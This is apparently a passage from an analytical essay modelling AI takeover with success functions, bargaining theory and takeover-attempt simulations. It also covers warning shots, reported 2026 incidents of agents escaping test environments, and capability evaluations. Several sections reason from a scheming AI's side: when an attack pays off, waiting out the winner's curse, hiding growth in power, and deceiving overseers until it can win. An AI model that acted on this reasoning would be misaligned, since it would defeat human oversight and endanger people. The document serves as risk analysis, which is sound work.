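This restraint depends on the threshold. Suppose the specialist has already taken everything humans own, and the first AI has a tenth of the specialist's strength. If m is 1, the first AI would win a fight 9% of the time. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the world's resources, the first AI could expect to end up with about 7% of the original total, and the specialist might offer it that much to avoid a fight. An AI that started with less than 7% would then gain by switching the specialist on. If m is 3, the first AI's expected share from fighting falls to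 0.08%, and Gans's conclusion nearly holds.

In a draft on the "polarity problem", the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. In their model, which measures power in time, the leading AI disables its rival if it can prepare an attack in less time than the rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. They describe this rule as a deterministic contest success function.

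Uncertainty about the times makes the forecast odds change smoothly, as it does for any threshold when the inputs are rough estimates. In one published example, the attack takes about 30 units of time, the lag is about 15 and the defence takes about 3, which gives the attacker a 0.3% chance of success. With the same uncertainty, that chance would be 32% if the attack took 20 units and 75% if it took 15.

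They conclude that the speed and shape of AI takeoff don't matter, because the rule depends only on the lag and the two preparation times. They acknowledge that this would not hold if success depended on relative capability. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and m is 1. If power doubles every six months, the leader is twice as strong as its rival and has a 67% chance of winning. If power doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as strong and has a 98% chance.

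Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that their model suits a conflict between AI and humans. Humans have no takeoff of their own that could lag behind the AI's, and disempowering them would probably look more like a conventional war than a hack that disables its target all at once. They recommend the models of conflict economics for that case.

### A takeover that can't fail

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when an AI would rather seize control than risk being switched off. The AI earns one unit of reward per step and multiplies the value of each later step by a discount factor γ. While it cooperates, humans shut it down with probability h at each step, so cooperation is worth

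1 / (1 − γ(1 − h))

A takeover costs C and always succeeds, after which nobody can shut the AI down. It is worth

γ/(1 − γ) − C

With γ at 0.99 and h at 1%, cooperation is worth about 50 units and a takeover is worth 99 − C, where C is the reward the AI loses by seizing control. The AI therefore seizes control if C is less than about 49 steps of reward. Saklakov concludes that an AI whose goals include no objection to harming humans will nearly always want to take over if it is patient enough. He also argues that no peaceful equilibrium exists once an AI loses nothing by trying, because humans who understand its incentives will shut it down first.

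To test how much this depends on certain success, suppose a takeover works with probability p and a failed one ends in shutdown. Its value falls to pγ/(1 − γ) − C, and the AI's attempt threshold becomes

p* = ((1 − γ)/γ) × (C + 1/(1 − γ(1 − h)))

With the same numbers and C at 1, p* is 52%. It rises to 93% if the chance that humans shut the AI down is only 0.1% per step, and drops to 10% if that chance is 10%. A higher chance of shutdown therefore makes an AI willing to gamble on worse odds.

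The claim that the AI will act at once or never also fails if its odds improve with time, as Saklakov accepts in a footnote. Suppose the power ratio starts low and doubles every 50 steps. With h at 1%, the AI does best to wait until its chance of winning reaches about 67% if m is 1, 82% if m is 3, and 93% if m is 10. On a steep curve, a short delay improves the odds a lot, so waiting remains worth the risk of shutdown until the odds are higher.

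Saklakov's equilibrium result still holds after the change because it takes the AI's incentive as given, but his broader conclusion that a misaligned AI defaults to confrontation does not. A weak AI with poor odds would be worse off fighting, so humans could live peacefully with it even if its goals conflicted with theirs. But if the AI's power is growing, humans might not want to wait until its odds improve.

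### Rival states and a pause

The moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues applies a logistic curve to two states that can race to superintelligence or pause. A state that races gains speed but accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. Whether it pauses depends on how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of winning safely.

In the model, two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race will both race if the uncertainty σ is 0.1 and the loss from a catastrophe is below 1.6 units. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever it expects the other to do. If σ is 0.2, these thresholds fall to 0.8 and 2.2, so a flatter curve makes states willing to pause over much smaller losses.

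The model works in essentially the same way if the ratio form replaces the difference form. In the original, racing multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). If racing multiplies a state's power by b, the ratio form multiplies its odds by b^m, and the rest of the calculation is the same. The result depends on how steeply a state's chance of winning rises with its relative power. With a pure threshold, neither of two equal states would pause alone, however harmful a catastrophe would be, although both might pause together if the loss from catastrophe exceeded 2.3 units.

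The model fixes the risk from racing at 15%, however strong the AI becomes relative to the people trying to control it, so it provides little information about the fight between humans and AI.

### The bargaining model of war

War destroys things that both sides want, so they could usually both do better with a deal. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein asks why AI systems and humans might fail to reach one. He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, reason strategically and are about as powerful as humans. He leaves out vastly stronger systems because they would have little reason to negotiate. The more unequal the sides are, the less the stronger one loses by fighting.

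He starts from the bargaining model that Fearon set out in 1995. Suppose humans and an AI side are dividing resources worth 1, the AI side would win a war with probability p, and war would destroy a share d of the resources. The AI side can expect p(1 − d) from war, so it will accept any share above that. Humans can expect (1 − p)(1 − d), so they will concede up to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). If p is 30% and d is 20%, both sides prefer any deal that gives the AI side between 24% and 44% to war.

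This bargaining range always has width d. The success function determines how much each side gets, but a deal exists under any such function, including a pure threshold, if both sides agree on the odds and the odds stay the same. The function's shape matters when the sides disagree about the odds or the odds are about to change.

### Disagreement about the odds

No deal is possible if the AI side's estimate of its own chance of winning exceeds the humans' estimate of that chance by more than d/(1 − d). With d at 20%, the limit is 25 percentage points.

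Goldstein gives many reasons why the odds would be hard to judge. Test scores don't translate into chances of victory, and AI systems behave unpredictably in new settings. The two sides have never fought before, and they would fight with unfamiliar methods, since biological weapons don't work on software. He recognises that this difficulty alone needn't make the two sides disagree about the odds, since both could be equally unsure. But he expects them to analyse evidence differently and to bluff. He also thinks many people will assume that AI systems can only ever be obedient tools, and so put the human chance of winning at 100%.

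A steep curve turns small disagreements about power into large disagreements about the odds. Suppose the AI side thinks it is 1.5 times as strong as humans, while humans think they are 1.5 times as strong as the AI side. If m is 1, their estimates of the AI side's chance of winning are 60% and 40%, and a deal is possible. If m is 3, the estimates are 77% and 23%, and no deal can satisfy both. If both sides agreed that one was far stronger, a disagreement of the same size about relative power would produce a much smaller gap between their estimates.

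### When a declining side prefers to fight now

Even with perfect information, a bargain can fail because one side is growing stronger. Goldstein expects AI systems to keep gaining power as developers use more data and computation, new abilities emerge suddenly, and AI systems improve other AI systems. Humans can't trust a deal if the AI side could demand better terms later. Humans may prefer a preventive war, or the AI side may expect one and strike first.

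The condition for this comes from the work of Fearon and another political scientist, Robert Powell. Let p1 be the AI side's chance of winning now and p2 its chance later. If humans fight now, they can expect (1 − p1)(1 − d). If they wait, the AI side will accept nothing below p2(1 − d), because it could get that much by fighting. Humans can therefore expect at most 1 − p2(1 − d), and they prefer to fight now if

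(1 − p1)(1 − d) > 1 − p2(1 − d)

which rearranges to

p2 − p1 > d/(1 − d)

The left side is the coming shift in the odds, and the right side is the amount saved by avoiding war, as a proportion of what would survive one. The AI side might promise to ask for less later, but nothing would force it to keep that promise.

Suppose the AI side's relative power doubles from 0.71 to 1.41 before humans can react. This increase is the same in every row of the table, and only the steepness of the curve differs.

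| Decisiveness (m) | AI side's chance before | Chance after | Shift in percentage points | Humans prefer to fight now if war destroys less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 59% | 17 | 15% |
| 3 | 26% | 74% | 48 | 32% |
| 10 | 3% | 97% | 94 | 48% |
| Pure threshold | 0% | 100% | 100 | 50% |

If war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, humans and AI systems can reach a deal on the flattest curve but not on the others, solely because those are steeper. Goldstein worries most about sudden jumps in capability, and he cites later work by Fearon in which rational sides can often bargain through a gradual shift in power. But on a steep curve, even gradual growth in capability produces a sudden shift in the odds of winning.

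Slow shifts are easier to manage because both sides can enjoy some of the benefits of peace in the meantime. If a share f of everything at stake comes before the shift, the AI side could let humans have all of it in advance. The condition for war then becomes

(1 − f)p2 − p1 > d/(1 − d)

Suppose relative power doubles every year, and each year of peace is worth a tenth of all the value that remains. On the flatter curve, with m at 1, the AI side takes 6.3 years to go from a 10% chance to a 90% chance, f is 49%, and the left side of the condition is 0.36. On the steeper curve, with m at 3, the same change takes 2.1 years, f is 20%, and the left side is 0.62. If war would destroy 30% of the value, the right side is 0.43, so a deal is possible only on the flatter curve, where the left side is smaller than the right.

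Some concessions would themselves shift the odds. An AI system grows stronger if humans let it improve itself and weaker if it accepts an off-switch. Goldstein compares this to a dispute over high ground, where whoever receives the land can use it to win the next fight. A compromise on self-improvement would still shift power a little, and if the odds rise steeply with relative power, that might be enough to make the next bargain fail.

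People might not launch a preventive attack even when the condition for benefiting from one is met. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that the United States or China would attack the other's AI programme, since both have nuclear weapons and policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They still think humans and an AI system could each have reason to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate.

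A conflict with an AI system also differs from a conflict between states because an early preventive attack might consist of switching off a few servers. This would destroy little, so even a small expected shift in the odds would justify it. An AI system that understood this would have a strong motive to hide how fast it was gaining power.

### Limits on a war that has started

Goldstein also asks whether the two sides could keep a war limited. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. So a side should hold back only if it thinks its opponent is more than 50% likely to do the same.

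Human enemies often reach that level of confidence without talking, by relying on what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, which are obvious stopping places such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Focal points work best when both sides have something similar to lose. AI systems might have no civilians, cities or territory, and their data centres might be inside human cities. Humans would then have nothing equivalent to spare in return for the safety of their own civilians.

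This argument doesn't depend on the success function, because the payoffs already include the results of fighting. But the success function does affect the rest of the model. If both sides expect any war to be total, d is higher, and they have more reason to avoid starting one.

### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein proposes a remedy for each cause of war. To reduce disagreement about the odds of winning, he suggests better capability tests, research into how AI systems work internally, war games, and AI systems that analyse evidence as humans do. These would reduce misjudgement but would not address a power shift that both sides foresee. An accurate test showing that AI systems were about to overtake humans could even prompt a preventive attack.

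To reduce power shifts, he suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems, which directly reduces p2 − p1. How much growth still allows a bargain depends heavily on the steepness, m. If war would destroy 20% and relative power grows in a single jump, with almost all the benefits of peace still to come, a bargain is possible for growth by a factor of up to 2.8 when m is 1, 1.41 when m is 3, and 1.11 when m is 10.

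Goldstein suggests property and contract rights for AI systems to encourage trade, which would help by giving both sides more to lose from war. He also suggests bringing AI systems into democratic institutions, because democracies rarely fight each other. That pattern may not extend to AI systems, since all the evidence comes from human societies.

He suggests creating focal points by separating civilian from military AI systems, publishing a "price list" that matches each human city to a computing cluster, or giving AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. But a territory with data centres and a power supply that humans couldn't shut off would increase the AI side's power and might cause the shift that makes humans want to fight.

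### Neither side is a single party

The bargaining model treats humans and AI systems as two unified parties, though neither is likely to be unified. Goldstein replies that AI systems could learn to act together, for example by pooling money, voting online and punishing systems that don't cooperate. They also wouldn't need a government to fight a guerrilla or civil war. He thinks the analysis applies to one powerful agent, a swarm of copies or a coalition, as long as it can gather enough power to rival human states.

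This answers the objection that AI systems couldn't fight a war, but it leaves open whom humans would bargain with. A deal with one AI system wouldn't bind its successor or a rival company's model. Humans are divided too, and a government that profits from its AI systems may refuse to join a preventive attack. Goldstein proposes building AI systems with varied designs to make coordination between them harder. That would make a united AI attack less likely but give humans more parties to negotiate with.

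Dividing AI among several agents also makes p1 and p2 harder to define. In the earlier example of ten AI agents, with m at 3, a lone rebel has almost no chance, but all ten together would probably win. Humans who expected the agents to unite could therefore have a reason to act preventively, even if no AI system were becoming more capable.

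## Whether early takeover attempts would fail and serve as warnings

If the odds of takeover rise smoothly with relative power, a weak AI system that tried to take over would usually fail. But a system that knows it is weak may not try, so there may be no failed attempt to serve as a warning. Whether failed attempts come before any successful one depends on what AI systems want, how well they judge their chances, and how much they differ from one another.

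### When an attempt is worth making

Let W be the value that an AI system places on winning, L the value it places on failing, and S the value of not trying for now, which includes any chance to try later. If p is its chance of winning, it gains by trying when

pW + (1 − p)L > S

Solving for p gives its attempt threshold:

p* = (S − L) / (W − L)

If winning is worth 100 to the system, failure 0 and staying loyal 90, then p* is 90%. If the system judges its odds correctly, it never acts on a chance below 90%, so its first attempt fails at most one time in ten, however gentle the success curve is. With m at 1, its relative power has to grow about 900-fold to raise its chance of winning from 1% to 90%, and people would see no attempt during that growth.

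The threshold p* is much lower for a system with little to lose. If its operators will replace it next week with a model that has other goals, not trying may be worth only 2, and p* falls to 2%. The system would then attempt a takeover even with a 98% chance of failure.

For a system whose power is growing, S is mostly the value of a later attempt. Suppose a system has half its opponents' power now, will match them in a few months, and gets nothing from loyalty or failure. If it lasts until then, its attempt will have a 50% chance of success. Trying now is better if its chance of lasting that long is below 67% when m is 1, below 22% when m is 3, and below 0.2% when m is 10. A gentle curve therefore makes early attempts more attractive, but only to systems that expect to be stopped if they wait.

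Differences in motive can also produce early failures, even among systems that judge their odds perfectly. Suppose the odds of success rise gradually for every system, and each attempts takeover once its odds reach a threshold that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. A single system would on average wait for a 50% chance. With ten systems, the one with the lowest threshold would on average act at 9%, and with a hundred, at 1%.

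### The case for early failures

The blog post *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (titotal, 2024) argues that the first AIs to attack would be those with the worst judgment. The title refers to a video of an online game in which a player called Leeroy Jenkins charges in while his team is still planning and gets everyone killed. Similarly, a foolish AI could attack early and expose the plans of more competent ones.

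titotal illustrates this with a simulation of 1,000 AI systems that all secretly plan to take over. Each one estimates how many years of preparation it needs to reach a target such as an 80% chance of victory, and attacks when that time is up. The right answer is 10 years. The estimates average 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and their errors are independent. Most of the systems are roughly right, but the first attack comes from the lowest estimate of the thousand, most often at about 3.8 years. In no run does it come close to 10.

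With only ten plotters, the first attack most often comes at about 7.5 years and is still almost always premature. With three, titotal finds a decent chance that the first attack is on time and an equally good chance that it is at least four years early, but an exact calculation gives a 12.5% chance that it is on time and about a 7% chance that it is at least four years early.

In another version, developers release the systems one after another over five years. As the systems improve, the preparation they need falls from 10 years to 1, and the standard deviation of their estimates of it falls from 3 years to 1. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack is 7.6 years premature and comes after 1.7 years, too soon for the best systems to prevent it.

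titotal also found settings in which the AI side wins. If the releases take 50 years, the preparation needed falls from 100 years to 1, and the standard deviation falls from 10 years to 0.1, even the most overconfident early systems are still preparing when accurate and much faster ones appear. When titotal cut the initial 100 years to 70, the first attack was premature again.

A premature attack isn't certain to fail, though. Its chance of success depends on how quickly relative power grows and on m, which sets how steep the success curve is. Suppose the plotters would have an 80% chance after ten years, but one of them attacks after 3.8 years. If relative power doubles every year, the attack has a 5% chance of success when m is 1 and about a 1 in 100,000 chance when m is 3. If relative power doubles only every four years, the chance is 58% when m is 1 and 14% when m is 3. An early attack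 could therefore succeed if relative power grows slowly and the curve is gentle.

Plotters might also attack early because waiting is dangerous. titotal points out that while a system waits, its operators could discover it or shut it down, the public could demand a ban on AI, or a more powerful AI with different goals could destroy the system. The weakest systems may be the most desperate, since they can expect to be replaced soonest. Further training could also change a system's goals, in which case surviving would do little to advance its current ones. One failed attack might set off others if the remaining plotters expected a security crackdown.

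titotal accepts that some AIs might allow for their own uncertainty and wait until they were 99.999% sure of winning, but sees no reason to think that all would. An AI that valued victory enough, which means an enormous W in the formula for p*, might even act on a chance of one in a million.

### The winner's curse

The first AI system to attempt a takeover is likely to have overestimated its own strength. This is similar to what economists call the winner's curse. When companies bid for an oil field, each has only a rough estimate of how much oil is there, and the highest bidder is often the one that overestimated most.

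Suppose every system acts once it believes its chance of winning is 90%, but its estimate of the power ratio is accurate only to a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, the most optimistic system acts first. The table gives that system's typical true chance of winning.

| Decisiveness (m) | A system that judges correctly | First of ten systems | First of a hundred systems |
|---|---|---|---|
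| 1 | 90% | 83% | 77% |
| 3 | 90% | 58% | 30% |
| 10 | 90% | 2% | 0.03% |

If the odds of takeover rise gradually with relative power, an AI system can badly misjudge its power and still estimate its odds almost correctly. The same mistake on a steep curve can lead a system to attack because it thinks it has a 90% chance when it has almost none. A sharp threshold would therefore produce failed attempts more reliably than a smooth curve if AI systems judged their power poorly. A smooth curve makes failed attempts more likely mainly when systems judge their power well but can't wait for better odds.

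Experienced bidders protect themselves from the winner's curse by bidding less, and a careful AI could similarly demand a larger margin before acting. In the middle row of the table, if all hundred systems waited until they believed their chance of success was 99.5%, the first to act would have a true chance of 90%. Waiting that long requires relative power to double only about one and a half more times. An AI planning a takeover can therefore make up for poor judgement with a fairly short extra wait, provided its less careful rivals wait too.

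Good security can also make the first visible attempt more dangerous. If operators reliably stop clumsy systems before they act, the first system to get through will probably be more capable and more likely to succeed.

### The case against early failures

titotal's argument needs plotters that differ. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, expects the most advanced AI systems to be very similar. Training such a system would cost far more than running it, so most organisations would use copies of an existing one. Competitors would imitate a method that had already worked, because a failed training run is so expensive, and developers would use each system to help build the next. If the first system were deceptive and its developers missed this, the others would probably be deceptive too. They could then coordinate and all rebel at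 once, with no early failure to warn anyone.

A commenter on the post objected that companies will train copies further for different tasks, which could give them different goals. Hubinger replied that once a system is general enough, such training mostly specifies which task to do rather than changing the system's underlying goals.

One commenter there made an argument that doesn't depend on AI systems being alike. The commenter distinguished three skills that could each improve gradually: taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether one could take over. But if AI systems become good at deceiving people and judging their chances before they become good at takeover, they will keep quiet until they are likely to win, and the first attempt will probably succeed. The commenter compared this to a mutiny. Discontent among a ship's crew can grow slowly for months, but the captain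 may get no warning, because the sailors know to say nothing until enough of them are ready.

Another commenter answered that the same reasoning would imply that people never deceive each other until they can take over the world. In practice, people lie and steal for much smaller gains, and some of them get caught. This commenter expected AI systems to do so too, and gave rough odds for several kinds of warning, assuming no sudden jump in ability and no solution to the alignment problem beforehand:

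- 90% for something comparable to a crime, such as embezzling a company's money
- 60% for major damage that would be huge news
- 20% for an attempt to take over the world that fails

The two commenters therefore disagreed less than they first seemed to. Both thought smaller warnings were quite likely, and neither expected a failed takeover. They mainly disagreed about whether the smaller warnings would make people much more careful.

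An AI system would plausibly become skilled at deception before it became skilled at takeover, since it can practise deceiving people in ordinary conversations and often sees how they react. It is more doubtful that it would learn to judge its chances of success that early, because it can't rehearse a takeover, may not know about hidden defences, and, as titotal notes, could be exposed by experiments to find out. Human plotters have the same problem, and only about half of attempted coups succeed. But a system that couldn't judge its chances accurately could still wait for a large margin of safety, so the argument doesn't depend on very good judgement.

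### Plotters that make the same mistakes

titotal's first simulation gives every plotter an independent error. Copies of one model would probably make many of the same errors, as they did in the estimation experiment described earlier.

To include this, split each plotter's error into a part that all plotters share and a part of its own. If ρ is the correlation between two plotters' errors, the private part has a standard deviation of 2√(1 − ρ) years. The lowest of 1,000 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations below the mean. The first attack therefore comes before the group's average estimate by about

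3.24 × 2√(1 − ρ) years

This is 6.5 years if the errors are independent and about 2 years if ρ is 0.9, which is roughly the figure for copies in that experiment. The average estimate may also be wrong, since the shared error has a standard deviation of 1.9 years. If the shared error makes all the plotters too pessimistic, even the first to attack may be fully prepared.

| Number of plotters | Independent errors: first attack before the group's average | Independent errors: first attack on time or late | ρ = 0.9: first attack before the group's average | ρ = 0.9: first attack on time or late |
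|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.5 years | Practically never | 2.0 years | 14% |
| 10 | 3.1 years | 0.1% | 1.0 year | 31% |
| 3 | 1.7 years | 12.5% | 0.5 years | 39% |

Premature attacks remain the most likely result, but they happen much closer to the time when the plotters would be ready. A two-year error can still ruin an attack. If relative power doubles every year and the plotters are aiming for an 80% chance of success, attacking two years early leaves them a 50% chance when m is 1 and a 6% chance when m is 3.

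A more varied group would give earlier warnings. Answers from different models in the same experiment had a correlation of 0.59, which would put the first of 1,000 attacks about 4.1 years before the group's average. Neither correlation comes from systems judging their chances of takeover, so these figures only show how much the result depends on assuming independence. Still, they suggest a drawback to relying on a single AI model throughout the economy, since its copies might all wait for the same moment.

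### How long people would have to react

A failed attempt is useful only if people have time to respond before a stronger system tries. Under the ratio form, the transition width of 81^(1/m) equals 6.3/m doublings of the power ratio. If the ratio doubles every T months, the rise from a 10% chance to a 90% chance takes

6.3T / m months

The table assumes that T is 4, that a system with a 10% chance of success tries and fails, that the failure reveals nothing new about the odds, and that governments need six months to restrict further development.

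| Decisiveness (m) | Time from a 10% chance to a 90% chance | AI side's chance six months after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 months | 24% |
| 3 | 8.5 months | 72% |
| 10 | 2.5 months | 99.97% |

The value of T is an assumption, because nobody has measured the power ratio between AI systems and humans. T would be longer if human defences were improving, and shorter if people kept handing more computers, money and responsibilities to AI systems. If T were 12, all the times in the table's middle column would triple.

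A sudden jump in capability would leave even less time. The notes titled *takes on takeoff* point out that there could be little or even "negative" time between a warning shot and the end. Time would be negative if, for example, a company already had a system able to take over when an older one tried and failed. Restricting future training would then be too late, and people would have to find and shut down the stronger system.

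### Whether people would recognise a warning

People might disagree about whether a failure was a takeover attempt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions an early version of a chatbot that threatened to blackmail and hack a user. Its developers hadn't intended this, but the report says it is unclear whether such cases foreshadow the more harmful behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. If a more capable system tried and failed to copy itself to another server, its operators might mistake the attempt for a software fault, fix it and carry on.

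The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, has proposed a way to make such judgements sooner. Its *Q&A* (2026) describes five levels of severity, adapted from the warning systems that intelligence agencies use. Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether people can still reverse what is happening. At level 3 there may be several warning signs at once, but operators can intervene. At level 4 the system may be hiding its actions and working against safety measures. IST's researchers expect control to erode gradually and say people often dismiss early signs in working products as "glitches".

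A recent dispute shows how hard agreement can be. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, OpenAI called this a warning shot "for the world". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI later called for slower development, but their sudden agreement made some people suspicious.

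Others think the incident shows much more about OpenAI's security than about AI. In IT Brew's *Should IT pros worry about rogue AI agents?*, Raj Ananthanpillai, who runs an identity-verification company, calls it "purely governance and operational failure". In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) writes that the agents weren't properly restricted and took a logical route to an outside server. He blames the panic on people who accepted the industry's stories about how powerful its products are.

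The same incident can be both a security failure and a warning about AI, because a badly secured test can still show what a system will do when security fails. But people who see only a security failure will want better barriers around the same systems, while those who see a warning about AI may want to stop building stronger ones.

Public division could make this worse. *warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether people can still hear warnings as they once did, now that political groups get their picture of the world from different algorithms. If one group believed an AI had tried to seize power and another believed a company had staged the event, a government might struggle to act.

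### Whether people would act on it

titotal expects a forceful response. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and led to two decades of extra airport security, and Chernobyl held back nuclear power for decades despite a fairly low death toll. A laughably weak first attack might make people complacent, but titotal doubts that they would stay complacent through a series of attacks, each stronger than the last.

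Yudkowsky and Soares draw a different lesson from the September 11 attacks, that a shock gives an opening to whoever has a plan ready. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that the United States responded partly by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to. As of August 2025, research that makes viruses more dangerous continued with few restrictions, even though COVID-19 had seemed an ideal occasion to ban it because many people suspected a laboratory leak.

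They also expect any warning to come from an AI much weaker than a superintelligence, which would let companies explain it away. If a terrorist used an AI to make a biological weapon, companies might argue that they needed to build better AI quickly to defend against the next one. Engineers may also learn little about the cause of a failure. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA could trace the probable causes to particular wires, pipes and materials. When an AI misbehaves, developers usually train it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what produced it. That could remove the visible signs but leave the motive in place.

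Even people who took a warning seriously might not slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence in which a disaster would harm the leader and the follower equally. In this model, each competitor expects the same harm from a disaster whether it wins or loses, so learning that a disaster would be worse doesn't make anyone stop. If each competitor thinks its own AI is safer, the warning speeds up the race. Suppose a competitor believes its own AI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 20% chance. If the harm from a disaster rises from 1 to 3, the expected harm the competitor avoids by winning rises from 0.1 to 0.3.

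In the moratorium model discussed earlier, states do the opposite and pause once they think a catastrophe would be bad enough. They do so because a pause reduces the risk in that model, whereas in the race model somebody builds the AI anyway. A warning shot is therefore more likely to slow development if competitors have a credible way to stop together. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* similarly concludes that a warning would work only if it led to new rules that changed competitors' incentives, such as liability for harm to others.

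Governments might not need a catastrophe to take AI risk seriously. The post *warning shots a theory* argues that politicians could usually risk waiting for a disaster because it was unlikely to kill them personally, whereas a single AI incident could kill everyone. It compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments understood before anyone had detonated one. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because those governments responded by building the weapons. A commenter disagreed with the post, arguing that most people change their minds in response to something vivid, but that realistic fiction might be vivid enough.

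*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds that AI companies' safety policies implicitly assume that preventive measures will work. If institutions can't learn from failures together and coordinate a response, they have to rely almost entirely on prevention, even where it can't remove all the risk. With the 2.5-month window in the table, they would have little chance of developing the ability to learn and respond together after a failed attempt. Governments and companies could decide beforehand who would investigate, which systems they would shut down and what evidence would justify restarting them.

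## Tests and incidents with current AI systems

No takeover attempts by AI systems have been recorded, so researchers cannot fit a success curve to them. The nearest substitutes are tests of how often AI agents complete difficult tasks, and several incidents in 2026 in which agents broke into real computer systems without permission. The tests give some evidence of how steeply success rises with ability, while the incidents are mainly evidence of when AI systems act.

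### Success against task length

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. METR finds this length by fitting a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of task length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains.

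If H is the model's 50% horizon and T is the length of a task, the curve is

p = (H/T)^β / (1 + (H/T)^β)

This is the ratio form. The model's horizon takes the place of the attacker's power, the task's length takes the place of the defender's, and the slope β takes the place of m. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, H80. The odds of success at that length are 4 to 1, so (H/H80)^β = 4, which gives

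β = ln 4 / ln(H/H80)

The table applies this to two of Anthropic's models.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Slope (β) | Transition width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original task suite | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.58 | About 1,800 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer task suite | At least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | At most 0.85 | At least 180 |

Taken at face value, the curve for Opus 4.5 is even flatter than the one Hwang fitted to seventeenth-century battles. The model's horizon would have to double almost 11 times to raise its chance of completing tasks of a given length from 10% to 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. At seven months per doubling, that increase would take more than six years.

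Much of this flatness probably comes from mixing tasks that differ in ways their length doesn't capture. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes a person is therefore a rough measure of how hard it is for an AI system, much as headcount is a rough measure of an army's strength.

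These proportions allow a rough correction to the fitted slope. METR normally runs each task six times. If the difficulty of tasks of the same length follows a bell curve, GPT-5's results imply that the slope for a single task is about three times the fitted slope. If the same correction held for Opus 4.5, its slope would be about 1.9 and its transition width about 10. GPT-5 got the same result every time on two-thirds of its tasks, so trying those again would not have helped.

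The slope also depends on a small number of tasks. A commenter under *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* counted only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range. Another noted that Grok 4, which has an unusually wide gap between its 50% and 80% horizons, failed some tasks that take a person two seconds or two minutes. A few such odd failures can pull down the 80% horizon and make the whole curve look flatter.

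The choice of statistical method matters more as models complete more of the tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If Opus 4.5's 50% horizon fell by 20% and its 80% horizon stayed the same, its slope would rise only to about 0.65. The difference between the two models in the table is not good evidence that the curve is getting steeper, because METR used different task suites for them and considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

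A bigger problem with applying any of these slopes to takeover is that nobody in these tests is working against the agent. A software task doesn't get harder while an agent works on it, but people under attack can change passwords, disconnect machines and call for help. METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear success criteria that a computer can check, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work.

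### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. It built a simulated corporate network that an attacker can take over completely in 32 steps, and estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs. A newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 in May, according to TokenFeed's *An AI just passed every cyberattack test Britain could design*.

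If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, the chance of finishing would be the chance of success at one step raised to the power 32. The same rule applies to an attacker that must win on every front. The share of runs that reached the end doubled, but under these assumptions success per step would have risen only from about 96.3% to 98.4%.

The curve is less steep than it looks, because percentages near 100 understate the improvement per step. Failures per step fell by more than half, raising the odds of success at each step from 26:1 to 62:1, a 2.4-fold increase. The odds of finishing the whole attack rose 3.5-fold, so in this range the chain is only about 1.4 times as decisive as a single step. The main effect of a long chain is that an attacker must be very reliable at each step to have a good chance of finishing.

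The per-step figures also depend heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. If 31 of the steps were easy and one was hard, success at the hard step would have risen from 30% to 60%, and the length of the chain would have made no difference. Ten runs are also very few. If both versions had a 45% chance of finishing each run, the newer one would still finish at least three more runs than the older one about 13% of the time.

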